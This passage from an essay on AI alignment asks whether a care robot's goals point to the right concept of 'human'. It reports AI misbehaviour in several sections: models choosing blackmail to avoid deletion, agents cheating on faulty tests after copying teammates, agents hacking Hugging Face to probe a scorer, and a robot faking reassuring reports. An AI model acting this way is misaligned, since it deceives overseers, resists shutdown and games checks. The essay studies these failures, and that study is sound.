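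The human also has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human and the robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts with no idea of its value. A human who ignores the robot will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot will infer a preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the hint will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.04 on the first two items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

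This works only if the robot knows that the human is giving hints. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) mentions the concern that a robot which reads people's actions as messages may be more sensitive to mistakes about whether those people are trying to teach. A nurse who walks past a mannequin in a drill may be showing the robot that mannequins don't matter, or she may not have seen the mannequin.

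Previously, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. An assistant trained with a standard learning method mostly learned to build little or nothing, because early in training its blocks were usually wrong and lost it points. The team's method learns to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search for good moves. With a simulated human, the assistant trained this way built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated a version of it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. When a player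 broke one or two blocks that the assistant had misplaced, it often removed similar ones.

This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully on an uncertain goal and learn from corrections. But the researchers had the plans, so during training they could score every block against the true goal. The care robot's designers have no such plan for "human", only labels and their own judgement. If they use these to score the robot, training rewards it for matching them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that language models could learn from assistance games in which another language model judges whether the assistant has completed the task. The judge's verdict would then replace θ, so training would also reward the assistant for matching the judge's mistakes.

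*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for assistance games played over many rounds. In the long run, the human and the assistant earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The assistant in these games learns its true reward after each round, whereas the care robot would see only how people reacted. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits if preferences can respond to the assistant's actions.

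*The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but objects that a robot that is unsure which utility function a person has may still assume that the person has one. This objection seems more serious for "a good life" than for "human", since the designers have a fairly definite idea of what they mean by "human". The paper also objects that a reward function inferred from people's behaviour may no longer hold once the robot has changed their surroundings, and this does apply to "human". For example, staff in a home with three mannequins have never had to show what they would want in a home with 100,000.

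### Whatever they call human, or human as they mean it

Cappelen and Dever draw a distinction that separates two instructions that sound the same, "protect whatever the designers call human" and "protect humans, as the designers mean the word". They apply it to people who borrow a word from an AI, so applying it to a robot that borrows a word from people reverses the roles.

In semantic deference, deferring is part of what the word means. For example, "gloobish" might mean "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". In metasemantic deference, deferring only explains how the word got its meaning. If the AI picks out a certain property, "gloobish" means that property. Semantic deference is easy but achieves little, because anyone can decide that "iliadic" will mean whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek and still have no idea what that is.

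A robot with a semantically deferential goal protects whatever its designers call human. A robot with a metasemantically deferential goal also gets its goal from its designers, but that goal is about humans. A third possibility is a semantically deferential goal that specifies a date, such as "protect whatever the designers called human on the day they switched me on". If the designers mistook a waxwork for a visitor that day, this goal would include protecting the waxwork.

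| What happens next | Whatever they call human now | Whatever they called human that day | Human, as they mean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the mistake | The waxwork counts | The waxwork counts | It does not count |
| The designers discover the mistake | It stops counting | It still counts | It never counted |
| The robot persuades them to call mannequins human | Mannequins count | They do not count | They do not count |

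The robot with the first goal has a reason to change how its designers use the word "human". It could persuade them to call mannequins human, or to stop calling an expensive resident human. Tying the goal to how the designers used the word on a fixed date removes this incentive but makes their mistakes at that time permanent. Only the metasemantic goal avoids both problems, and it also lets the robot treat a discovery about who is human as new knowledge rather than a change in the word's meaning.

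The Bayesian robot shows why manipulation would be pointless for a robot with this goal. If it pays a designer to say "mannequins count", she will say so whether the goal is about H or L. Her statement is equally likely on either hypothesis, so a robot that understands why she said it will keep the probability of H at 60 per cent.

Cappelen and Dever warn that metasemantic deference is harder to arrange. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them as knowing more about the subject, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that such respect is appropriate for AI systems. This worry mostly disappears when a robot defers to its designers, because they know better than a new robot what they mean by "human". But the designers would still have to know what makes a robot's state take its meaning from them.

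### When the goal becomes the signal

Yudkowsky warned that unless engineers define his design very carefully, the system's supposed goals will probably turn out to be "mere proxies" for whatever signals can adjust them. Suppose a program gives more weight to H whenever it receives the words "living people", and more to L whenever it receives "things that look human". Calling these weights probabilities does not make them evidence about anything. If the robot works for whichever goal has more weight, it may do best by sending itself the signal for the easier one. The problem of the pointing finger then recurs in the part of the system that was supposed to solve it.

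In another of his dialogues, the programmer tries to repair the AI that wants to fill the universe with copies of him. The AI decides that its real goal must be to maximise his satisfaction with its goals, and offers to rewire his brain. When he objects, it replies that he will soon be satisfied with that too.

Yudkowsky made much the same criticism of Hibbard's 2004 plan. As he described it, people's agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness so defined would reinforce its behaviour. Hibbard had a sensible reason for changing his 2001 design. People might one day be happier in other physical forms, and he wanted the machine to keep learning to recognise them as human. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could fill the world with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

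Hibbard again relied on the human consensus, which he expected an intelligent machine to learn. People would surely agree that a speaker is not a person, but in the plan as Yudkowsky describes it, agreement is the reward, so the machine needs only something that triggers the reward. If agreement were instead evidence about happiness, a speaker that the machine built itself would be worthless.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent can also avoid the signal. In one experiment, the agent is a simulated child that can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching a pile of money earns 10 points if the right career is banker, and reaching a stethoscope earns 1 point if it is doctor. Each step loses 0.1 points. Both parents would say "doctor", and the agent learns this over many attempts. But its goal gives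 the two careers equal weight until it actually hears an answer, so it goes straight for the money without asking. It counts this as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points, but by its parents' standard it has earned −0.1.

The care robot in the fire was also uncertain, but it wanted to ask because its probabilities were about something already settled, whereas the child's goal depended on which answer it heard. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if it only discovers facts outside the agent's control. In their example, an agent can't influence a goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, but if its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. It also can't influence a goal defined as what somebody would have written if the agent had never been switched on. In the experiment, an agent whose goal was what the mother would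 have said if it had gone straight to her took the stethoscope at once and earned 0.9 points.

The care robot's goal could likewise be about what its designers meant before they switched it on. That protects the goal from manipulation by the robot, but it requires more work from the designers. Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent will almost certainly be able to manipulate a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running, so designers who want a process the agent can't influence have to settle a great deal in advance. They add that if an agent learns by "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent".

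Probably the most serious difficulty for this approach is that the robot, though it no longer needs the right concept of a human at the start, still needs roughly the right concepts of its designers and of meaning something. If its state for "what they meant" is really about the words that arrive at its microphone, more words won't correct it. Relying on these two concepts may still be worthwhile, because they would also serve for "harm" and "safe", and as long as the robot has them roughly right, the designers can correct its mistakes about everything else.

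It is also unclear which later changes of mind the robot should respect. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people's goals are partly undetermined and easy to manipulate, and that nobody has found a principled line between advising someone and brainwashing them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky revised what he thought the goal should refer to. He later connected that proposal to how he would have classified the training examples if he had known more or thought faster. In his 2006 exchange with Hibbard, he said he couldn't think of any positive proposal from the 2001 work that he would still call correct, except perhaps the standard calculation of the value of information.

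### "My children"

Some human values refer to the person who holds them. Suppose Maria has two children, Ana and Leo, and wants above all to keep "my children" safe. A robot that learned this value from her could end up with any of three goals: to protect Ana and Leo, to protect Maria's children, or to protect its own children. Maria would want it to have the second. The first leaves out a baby she has next year, and the third leaves out all her children and might include copies of the robot's software.

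A forum post, *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, raises this problem about copying values that contain "self-referential pointers". One commenter thought it was not a real problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a simpler version. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. Their solution is to give the robot the fixed objective of increasing the human's reward. The robot then tries to satisfy Maria's values as hers, without adopting them as its own, so "my" still refers to Maria.

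That is a good solution for a system that represents whose values it is serving. It does not protect a system that simply learns to want what people appear to want, and such a system may get even the concept "human" wrong. Putnam's speakers pointed at a glass and meant "the same liquid as this". People may similarly think of humans as "creatures of the same kind as us", and a robot that copied this thought word for word would have a goal about robots. Watching people would not reveal the mistake, because everyone the robot watches is human and would behave the same way whether their goal was "protect humans" or "protect your own kind". The robot could ask its designers which they meant, but if they answered "Protect us", it would have to understand that "us" did not include the robot.

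## Whether a concept the AI has is one its goals use

A robot could understand that "us" means its designers and still have a goal that doesn't use this knowledge. Suppose the care robot's world model has separate variables for whether a figure is a living human (H), whether it looks human (L) and whether the labellers would tag it as human (T), and that it predicts all three accurately. Its planner scores possible futures by one of these variables. The planner could use any of the three without making the predictions less accurate, so the world model's accuracy doesn't determine which one it uses. Three robots with the same world model could therefore identify the same figures as human but carry different figures out of a fire.

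Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem lies in connecting an AI's goals to the right concept. Modern AI systems have already solved most of the problem if the main difficulty is forming that concept. But if the main difficulty is connecting it to their goals, we can predict little about what they will do from their knowledge of people.

### Values about things nobody observes

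Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, studies the connection with a deliberately simple model of a person. The person has a causal model of the world, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and chooses actions A to maximise

E[u(X) | do(A)],

the expected value of a utility function u, which depends on the variables X in that model. Most of these variables are hidden, or latent. Our eyes receive light, and we infer trees, cars and other people from it. Our values are mostly about the things we infer. You may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, though you will never find out.

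Suppose the manager of the care home wants each resident to have a good night. She is asleep at the time, so all she observes is the robot's report in the morning, which says "quiet" or "disturbed". In her causal model, the robot's care affects the night and the night affects the report. She believes that 90 per cent of nights are good, and that the report says "quiet" after 95 per cent of good nights and 20 per cent of bad ones. When she reads "quiet", she puts the probability of a good night at

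0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.977.

Her estimates average 0.9 over all the reports, which is correct. But a robot that aims to raise her estimate can write "quiet" every morning. This adds an arrow from the robot straight to the report. As long as she doesn't know about it, her estimate goes up to 0.977, although nobody sleeps any better. It would stay at 0.977 even if only half the nights were good.

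In Wentworth's own example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world lower if they notice mass graves in the pictures, but they rarely notice any, so the AI learns that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not exist in their model of the world, just as genetic engineering didn't exist in a premodern thinker's. The AI also can't work out everything people value from their behaviour. People's choices depend on their estimates of the world, and the AI can't learn from those choices how much people value things the choices never affect, such as the happiness of distant strangers.

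The obvious remedy, having the robot care about the night itself and not the manager's estimate of it, raises the pointers problem. "A good night" is a variable in the manager's model, and we have to say what it corresponds to in the world or in the robot's model, if anything, and what "corresponds" means. Sometimes a variable corresponds to nothing. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and it is hard to say what an AI should do for that person if there are no ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model will then predict the world badly, while one that keeps its own model has no variable to which it can attach the person's values.

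Wentworth accepts that many concepts correspond to something, as his natural abstraction hypothesis implies. A capable robot that works among people will almost certainly have a variable close to H. It is less likely to have one for "a good night", which might mean eight hours' sleep, waking up rested, or not having been lonely.

### Having the concept and pointing to it

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates several difficulties that share the name "pointers problem". One is a mismatch of ontologies, in which the AI divides up the world differently from us and has no variable like ours. Another, which Demski calls the compressed pointer problem, is that designers can't write out human values in full, so they must use a small amount of information, such as the loss function in training, to direct the AI towards those values. Designers could still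 face this second problem with an AI that had every human concept.

Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models these problems in detail but has no variable for depression, while its users want depression cured and can't follow the details. The AI shouldn't aim to convince them that it has cured depression, and it shouldn't discard its better model.

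Wentworth suggested looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and proposes testing whether users have reason to believe that the AI's estimates follow the truth about depression rather than the users' own opinion of it. Users could even come to trust the AI's judgement above their own, as they might trust a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for work on depression.

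This is a good account of what the manager should want from her robot, but it doesn't tell her whether her robot provides it. She already believes that the morning reports follow the truth. Demski adds that people can inspect an AI's design and judge whether it is trying to fool them, and a robot that always wrote "quiet" would presumably fail a decent inspection.

In the compressed pointer problem, picking out a concept takes far less information than describing a human being from scratch. If the robot's world model contains a million concepts, about 20 bits are enough to pick out one of them, since 2^20 is a little over a million. But a pointer to L can be just as short as a pointer to H, so preferring short pointers doesn't help select the right one. The designers still need evidence from cases that fit one concept but not the other.

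People's behaviour may not supply this evidence. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that many combinations of values and reasoning fit the same behaviour, and that preferring simpler combinations doesn't rule out the wrong ones. If a resident always takes two sugars in her tea, she may like sweet tea and be good at getting what she likes. Or she may hate it and be equally good at choosing what she hates. The second theory is absurd, but it is hardly more complicated than the first and it predicts every cup. Armstrong concludes that an AI needs some of the assumptions people use to understand each other, and Demski agrees that these would help. Even an AI that used them would face the mismatch if nothing in its own model corresponded to what the resident wants.

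### Knowing what people meant and not caring

Some people argue, much as Hibbard did about the smileys, that none of this should worry us because any AI clever enough to be dangerous will understand the instruction "be friendly". Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered that an AI could understand exactly what we meant and still not care.

Bensinger argues that if designers want to tell the AI to adopt the right values as soon as it is clever enough to know what they are, they have to build that instruction into an early version, which doesn't yet understand it. They must therefore give the early version some test of what counts as friendly. If the test is slightly wrong, the later version will understand the mistake perfectly but have no reason to correct it, because its goals are based on the faulty test.

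His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) compared this with contraception. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children. When people learn this, they keep the desire and don't decide that contraceptives are wicked.

The comparison shows that knowing a designer's purpose need not change a goal, but it is weaker as a prediction about current AI. Carlsmith explains why in a 2025 essay on how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe. Natural selection could not have given our ancestors a goal about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. But developers train a language model on a vast amount of human writing before they start to shape its motives, so by then it already has concepts such as honesty and harm. Bensinger's early version, which is too simple to understand its instructions,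 is no longer typical. Carlsmith grants that a system can have these concepts without acting on them, but thinks that having them so early makes its motives more likely to use them.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) claimed that language models had already solved much of value identification, a problem that MIRI had expected to be hard. The problem is to produce an explicit function that engineers can consult and that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett didn't say that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cared about human values, or that MIRI thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

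Barnett reminded readers of the examples that MIRI's researchers had used. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagined a person who wishes for his mother to get further from the centre of a burning building but doesn't say he wants her alive and unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 would understand both requests. Its answers could also show an engineer which outcomes were bad, so Barnett thought engineers would soon be able to use a model's answers as an adequate "human value function".

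Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes mattered because it made them hard to put into an AI's preferences, and a good predictive model doesn't put them there. Barnett answered that he had said as much himself, and that MIRI used to present both tasks as difficult.

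In the comments on Barnett's post, one critic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it helps with alignment. A defender of Barnett replied that a language model inside an AI system is much better placed to answer than a stranger, because it can share the system's information, follow its reasoning, and respond quickly enough to be consulted about every decision.

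A built-in adviser is more useful than a stranger, as the defender says, but it still judges only the planner's descriptions. If the company has the robot consult a language model, the model will correctly classify mannequins as non-residents. But it won't flag a plan described as "100,000 residents safe and well", even if those residents are mannequins. Barnett's function evaluates descriptions, whereas the manager wants the robot to be right about what happens in the bedrooms. This doesn't refute Barnett, who claimed only that the function had become easier to obtain and seems to be correct about that.

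Another commenter challenged MIRI's side more directly by questioning the common claim that a model merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. The commenter asked what would make that claim true or false, and how anyone would know. One participant suggested that current models do care about our preferences, though not robustly. He said he would change his mind about the difficulty of alignment if developers could build models that resist users' attempts to trick them into breaking their rules, without extra input or output filters.

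### How exact does the goal have to be?

A perfectly learned concept can still make a bad goal, as with Yudkowsky's machine that wires people's faces into permanent smiles. The care robot could go wrong in the same way with a perfect concept of humans. If its goal is that no human in the building should fall, it could keep all 40 residents in bed. That would meet the goal, since the residents are all living humans and none of them would fall, but the manager would be horrified.

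In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods will give AI systems a complicated mix of strange motives, and that a superintelligence with such motives would be fatal. Carlsmith agrees that the motives may well be strange, and that if an AI optimises very hard for a slightly wrong long-term goal, the result may be worthless to us. But he argues that developers don't need to build that kind of AI and can instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

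He draws a comparison with image classifiers. People can construct pictures that fool a classifier but wouldn't fool a person, so the classifier evidently doesn't sort pictures quite as we do. It may still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

The effect of the care robot's mistakes about who is human depends on whether it pursues the concept or respects it. A robot that maximises the number of "humans" in its care will look for whatever is easiest to acquire that it still classes as human. Suppose instead that its rule is never to push past a human, and that it fails to recognise one person in a thousand. It will break the rule about once in a thousand encounters, but it has no motive to seek out the people it can't recognise. If a person is obstructing one of its other goals, however, a gap in its concept becomes useful to it. Carlsmith mentions this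 danger, that an AI will find the nearest strategy its scruples don't forbid. He also admits that strange motives make it harder to predict how those scruples will apply in new situations, and he describes relying on such scruples in AIs smarter than humans as extremely dangerous.

### The coin and the keys

The experiments that first made this problem familiar date from 2022 and used small networks. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The best-known example is Langosco and colleagues' AI, which had learned to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

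The AI could do well in training without representing coins at all, so it isn't a clear example of an AI with the right concept and the wrong goal. Another of the team's games is more useful here. In it, the AI earned its reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When the researchers tested the AI with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. It could evidently detect chests, since it opened them, but it had come to treat keys as worth having for their own sake.

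### Teaching Claude the reasons

Research on large language models now gives better evidence, because the relevant concept often appears in the text these models write before they act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI assigned to serve American interests learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The others gave the models chances to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

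A typical model that chose blackmail wrote that this was an ethical grey area and "could be considered blackmail", and then did it because of its assigned goal. It had the concept and had applied it correctly. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests. (A token is a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word.)

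| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| The same method with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people with ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's constitution | 19% |

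Training on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Training on advice to human users worked far better, despite being much less like the test, and the model trained this way also did best on a broader set of automated tests. When a model with this training was asked to accept its own deletion, it considered blackmail, called it manipulative, and decided to accept the deletion.

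The most likely explanation is that training strengthened the link between the model's existing ethical concepts and its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues have a somewhat different explanation. They think the original model read the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which supports their view. If they are right, the training may have changed which character the model plays, and the model took on that character's goals.

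Their results also distinguish knowing about a value from holding it. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Later reinforcement learning improved models' recall of facts about the constitution but not their scores on open-ended questions about values. However, across many experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less.

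A low score on these tests can have other causes. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar dilemmas, and it scored close to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was largely because the model recognised that it was being tested, and its score rose to about 8 per cent when researchers partly suppressed that recognition. In July 2026, Anthropic reported new kinds of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces, including altering records and hiding a change to a program. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment therefore shows that training can make a model act on a concept in situations unlike the training, but not that this usually happens.

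### Cheating with and without company

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It is a good test of what an AI's goals are about, because the AI can get the score without doing the intended task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for the program was faulty, and an agent could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

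In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record held only honest work, 4 per cent cheated, but when it included a cheat that had been "accepted", 94 per cent did. The models' weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. Behaviour varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

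One could say that these agents wanted to follow the rules but were mistaken about which rules were in force. People who see a colleague break a rule and get approval for it may conclude that nobody enforces the rule any more. In their written reasoning, the agents often mentioned that the cheat was recorded as accepted. When Vaid added a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying dropped from 96 to 68 per cent.

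But 68 per cent is still a large majority. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Those agents could hardly have thought that cheating was allowed. Their behaviour better fits Vaid's other explanation, that a teammate's cheat shows agents how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. This implies that they were already willing to cheat but didn't know how.

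On either explanation, nothing suggests that the agents lacked the concept of cheating. The experiments also raise doubt about whether each model's goals use a single concept. A care robot might reliably protect living humans when it works alone, but start counting mannequins after it sees another robot do so and pass inspection. Vaid found that the effect can persist. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

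### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outside researchers found in the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The attacking agents' main goal seems to have been to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

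These agents clearly distinguished solving a task as intended from getting the scorer to accept a solution, and they worked hard at the second. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so hundreds of agents were trying to pass a check that existed only in their model of the scorer, much as Wentworth's person tries to please ghosts.

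It is less clear that they valued a passing score for its own sake. Some took part in experiments that risked their own scores to gather information for the rest. The agents were also a small part of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to a model's goals. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

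Still, the case shows that a company could take little comfort from its robot's knowledge of people. A robot whose main goal was to pass inspections would need an excellent concept of humans to work out which mannequins the inspectors would mistake for residents.

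## What tests of recognition and of internal states can show

Inspectors can watch how the care robot responds to well-chosen cases, or they can open it up and study the states behind its responses. Researchers disagree about how much either kind of evidence can establish. To tell H, L and T apart by behaviour, inspectors need cases in which being a living human, looking human and getting a "human" tag don't go together:

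| Case | Living human (H) | Looks human (L) | Labellers would tag as human (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waxwork that fools the labellers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waxwork with its stand showing | No | Yes | No |
| Buried man with one boot showing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sleeper whom the labellers take for bedding | Yes | No | No |

H and T differ only where the labellers are wrong, so the labellers' answers can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, the inspectors have to know something the labellers didn't, perhaps that a figure is a waxwork because they put it there themselves.

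### Person detectors in unfamiliar conditions

Much of the published evidence is about how well detectors work in conditions unlike those they were trained in. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested person detectors for drones. Engineers set a threshold that allowed one false detection per frame in the original locations, but the same threshold allowed up to 3.08 in new ones.

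Some people are also harder to detect than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults. Children take up less of a picture, which may explain part of the gap. The detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate by day, but at night they missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men.

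The evidence conflicts on whether detectors miss people with darker skin more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites an earlier finding that they do. But Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 29.7 per cent for darker skin and 30.2 per cent for lighter skin, a difference that chance could explain.

Posture also affects whether a detector finds a person. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) put simulated workers on a simulated building site. A detector trained on 200 photographs found 54.6 per cent of the workers when they stood upright, and about 17 percentage points fewer when they knelt or bent. The gap was 29 points among the most clearly visible figures, and it was still 18 after the researchers shrank the standing figures to the height of the kneeling ones. They also found signs that an automatic filter, meant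 to remove unreliable data, rejects kneeling people more often than others. If a company uses such a filter to choose both its training and its test pictures, its test results will not reveal the weakness that the filter helped to cause.

The care robot's score could hide a similar weakness. Suppose 1,000 of its million test images show somebody lying on the floor, and the detector misses 600 of them. If it makes only 400 errors on everything else, it still scores 99.9 per cent while missing most of the residents who have fallen.

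Some systems use a proxy deliberately. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a camera that finds people by how their clothing reflects light, which helps rescuers find someone in an unusual posture. According to the paper, the camera would raise many false alarms in a clothes shop. The camera's internal state clearly responds to clothes, and rescuers can use it safely because they know this.

Cars are a less reassuring example. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), Kidd and Spivey drove three cars at night towards a moving mannequin. When the mannequin wore black and the road was well lit, a Honda slowed by 39 per cent and a Mazda by 84 per cent. When it wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, neither car slowed. The third car, a Subaru, avoided the mannequin in all but one of its 53 trials. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing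 may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), strips in these positions help human drivers recognise a moving person quickly.

Testing organisations design these mannequins to look like people to a car's sensors. The test therefore rewards a response to L, and a car that braked only for living humans would fail it. Kidd and Spivey warn that the standard mannequins may encourage car makers to design too narrowly. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, cars in night-time pedestrian tests by the American motoring organisation AAA avoided none of the collisions in 2019 but 60 per cent in 2025. High-visibility clothing had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

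### Shortcuts

Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works on the usual tests but fails in harder conditions. The neural network that recognised the weather instead of tanks would have been using one. In a documented case from 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures in its data set. They compared such systems to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues.

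In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks make these mistakes because they use real patterns that people can't see. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information about what the photographs showed.

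These results still matter for current systems. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that models combining vision and language can be at least as vulnerable to deliberate deception as ordinary detectors.

### Things and their reflections

When a photograph includes a mirror, the number of things in it can differ from the number that appear to be there. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked 40 models to count things in photographs with mirrors and glass. One photograph has five images of cats but only four cats, because one cat also appears in a mirror. Each photograph came with about seven questions, some about the images and others about the things themselves, such as how many cats appear both directly and in reflection.

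The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly in 13.4 per cent of the groups. People averaged 96.0 per cent. This is a severe way to score a model, since one that got each of seven independent questions right three times in four would complete only

0.75^7 ≈ 13.3 per cent

of its groups. A second measure is fairer. It considers only the groups in which a model had counted the visible images correctly, and asks how well the model did on the remaining questions. On these, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 73 out of 100 and people scored 99.5.

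Models may have more of this ability than they normally use. When Lu and colleagues showed another model, Qwen3.8-27B, all the questions in a group together, the share of groups it completed rose from 7.4 to 24.0 per cent. Seeing a question about reflections next to one about cats presumably helped it distinguish the two. Raising the picture resolution beyond a modest level made no difference to that share, so better cameras alone would not solve the problem.

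Other tests suggest that models sometimes answer from what is typical instead of what is in the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of animals with an extra leg, and the models gave the right number of legs only 2.1 per cent of the time. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models averaged 91.6 per cent on ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on altered ones, while people scored about 98 per cent on both. The models' wrong answers clustered on the usual number, which poor counting alone would not explain. Such errors could be dangerous in a care home, where many residents have unusual bodies or postures.

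### Three readings of the Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was then more than 100 metres away, and the car could have stopped in about 40 metres, even within its braking limits.

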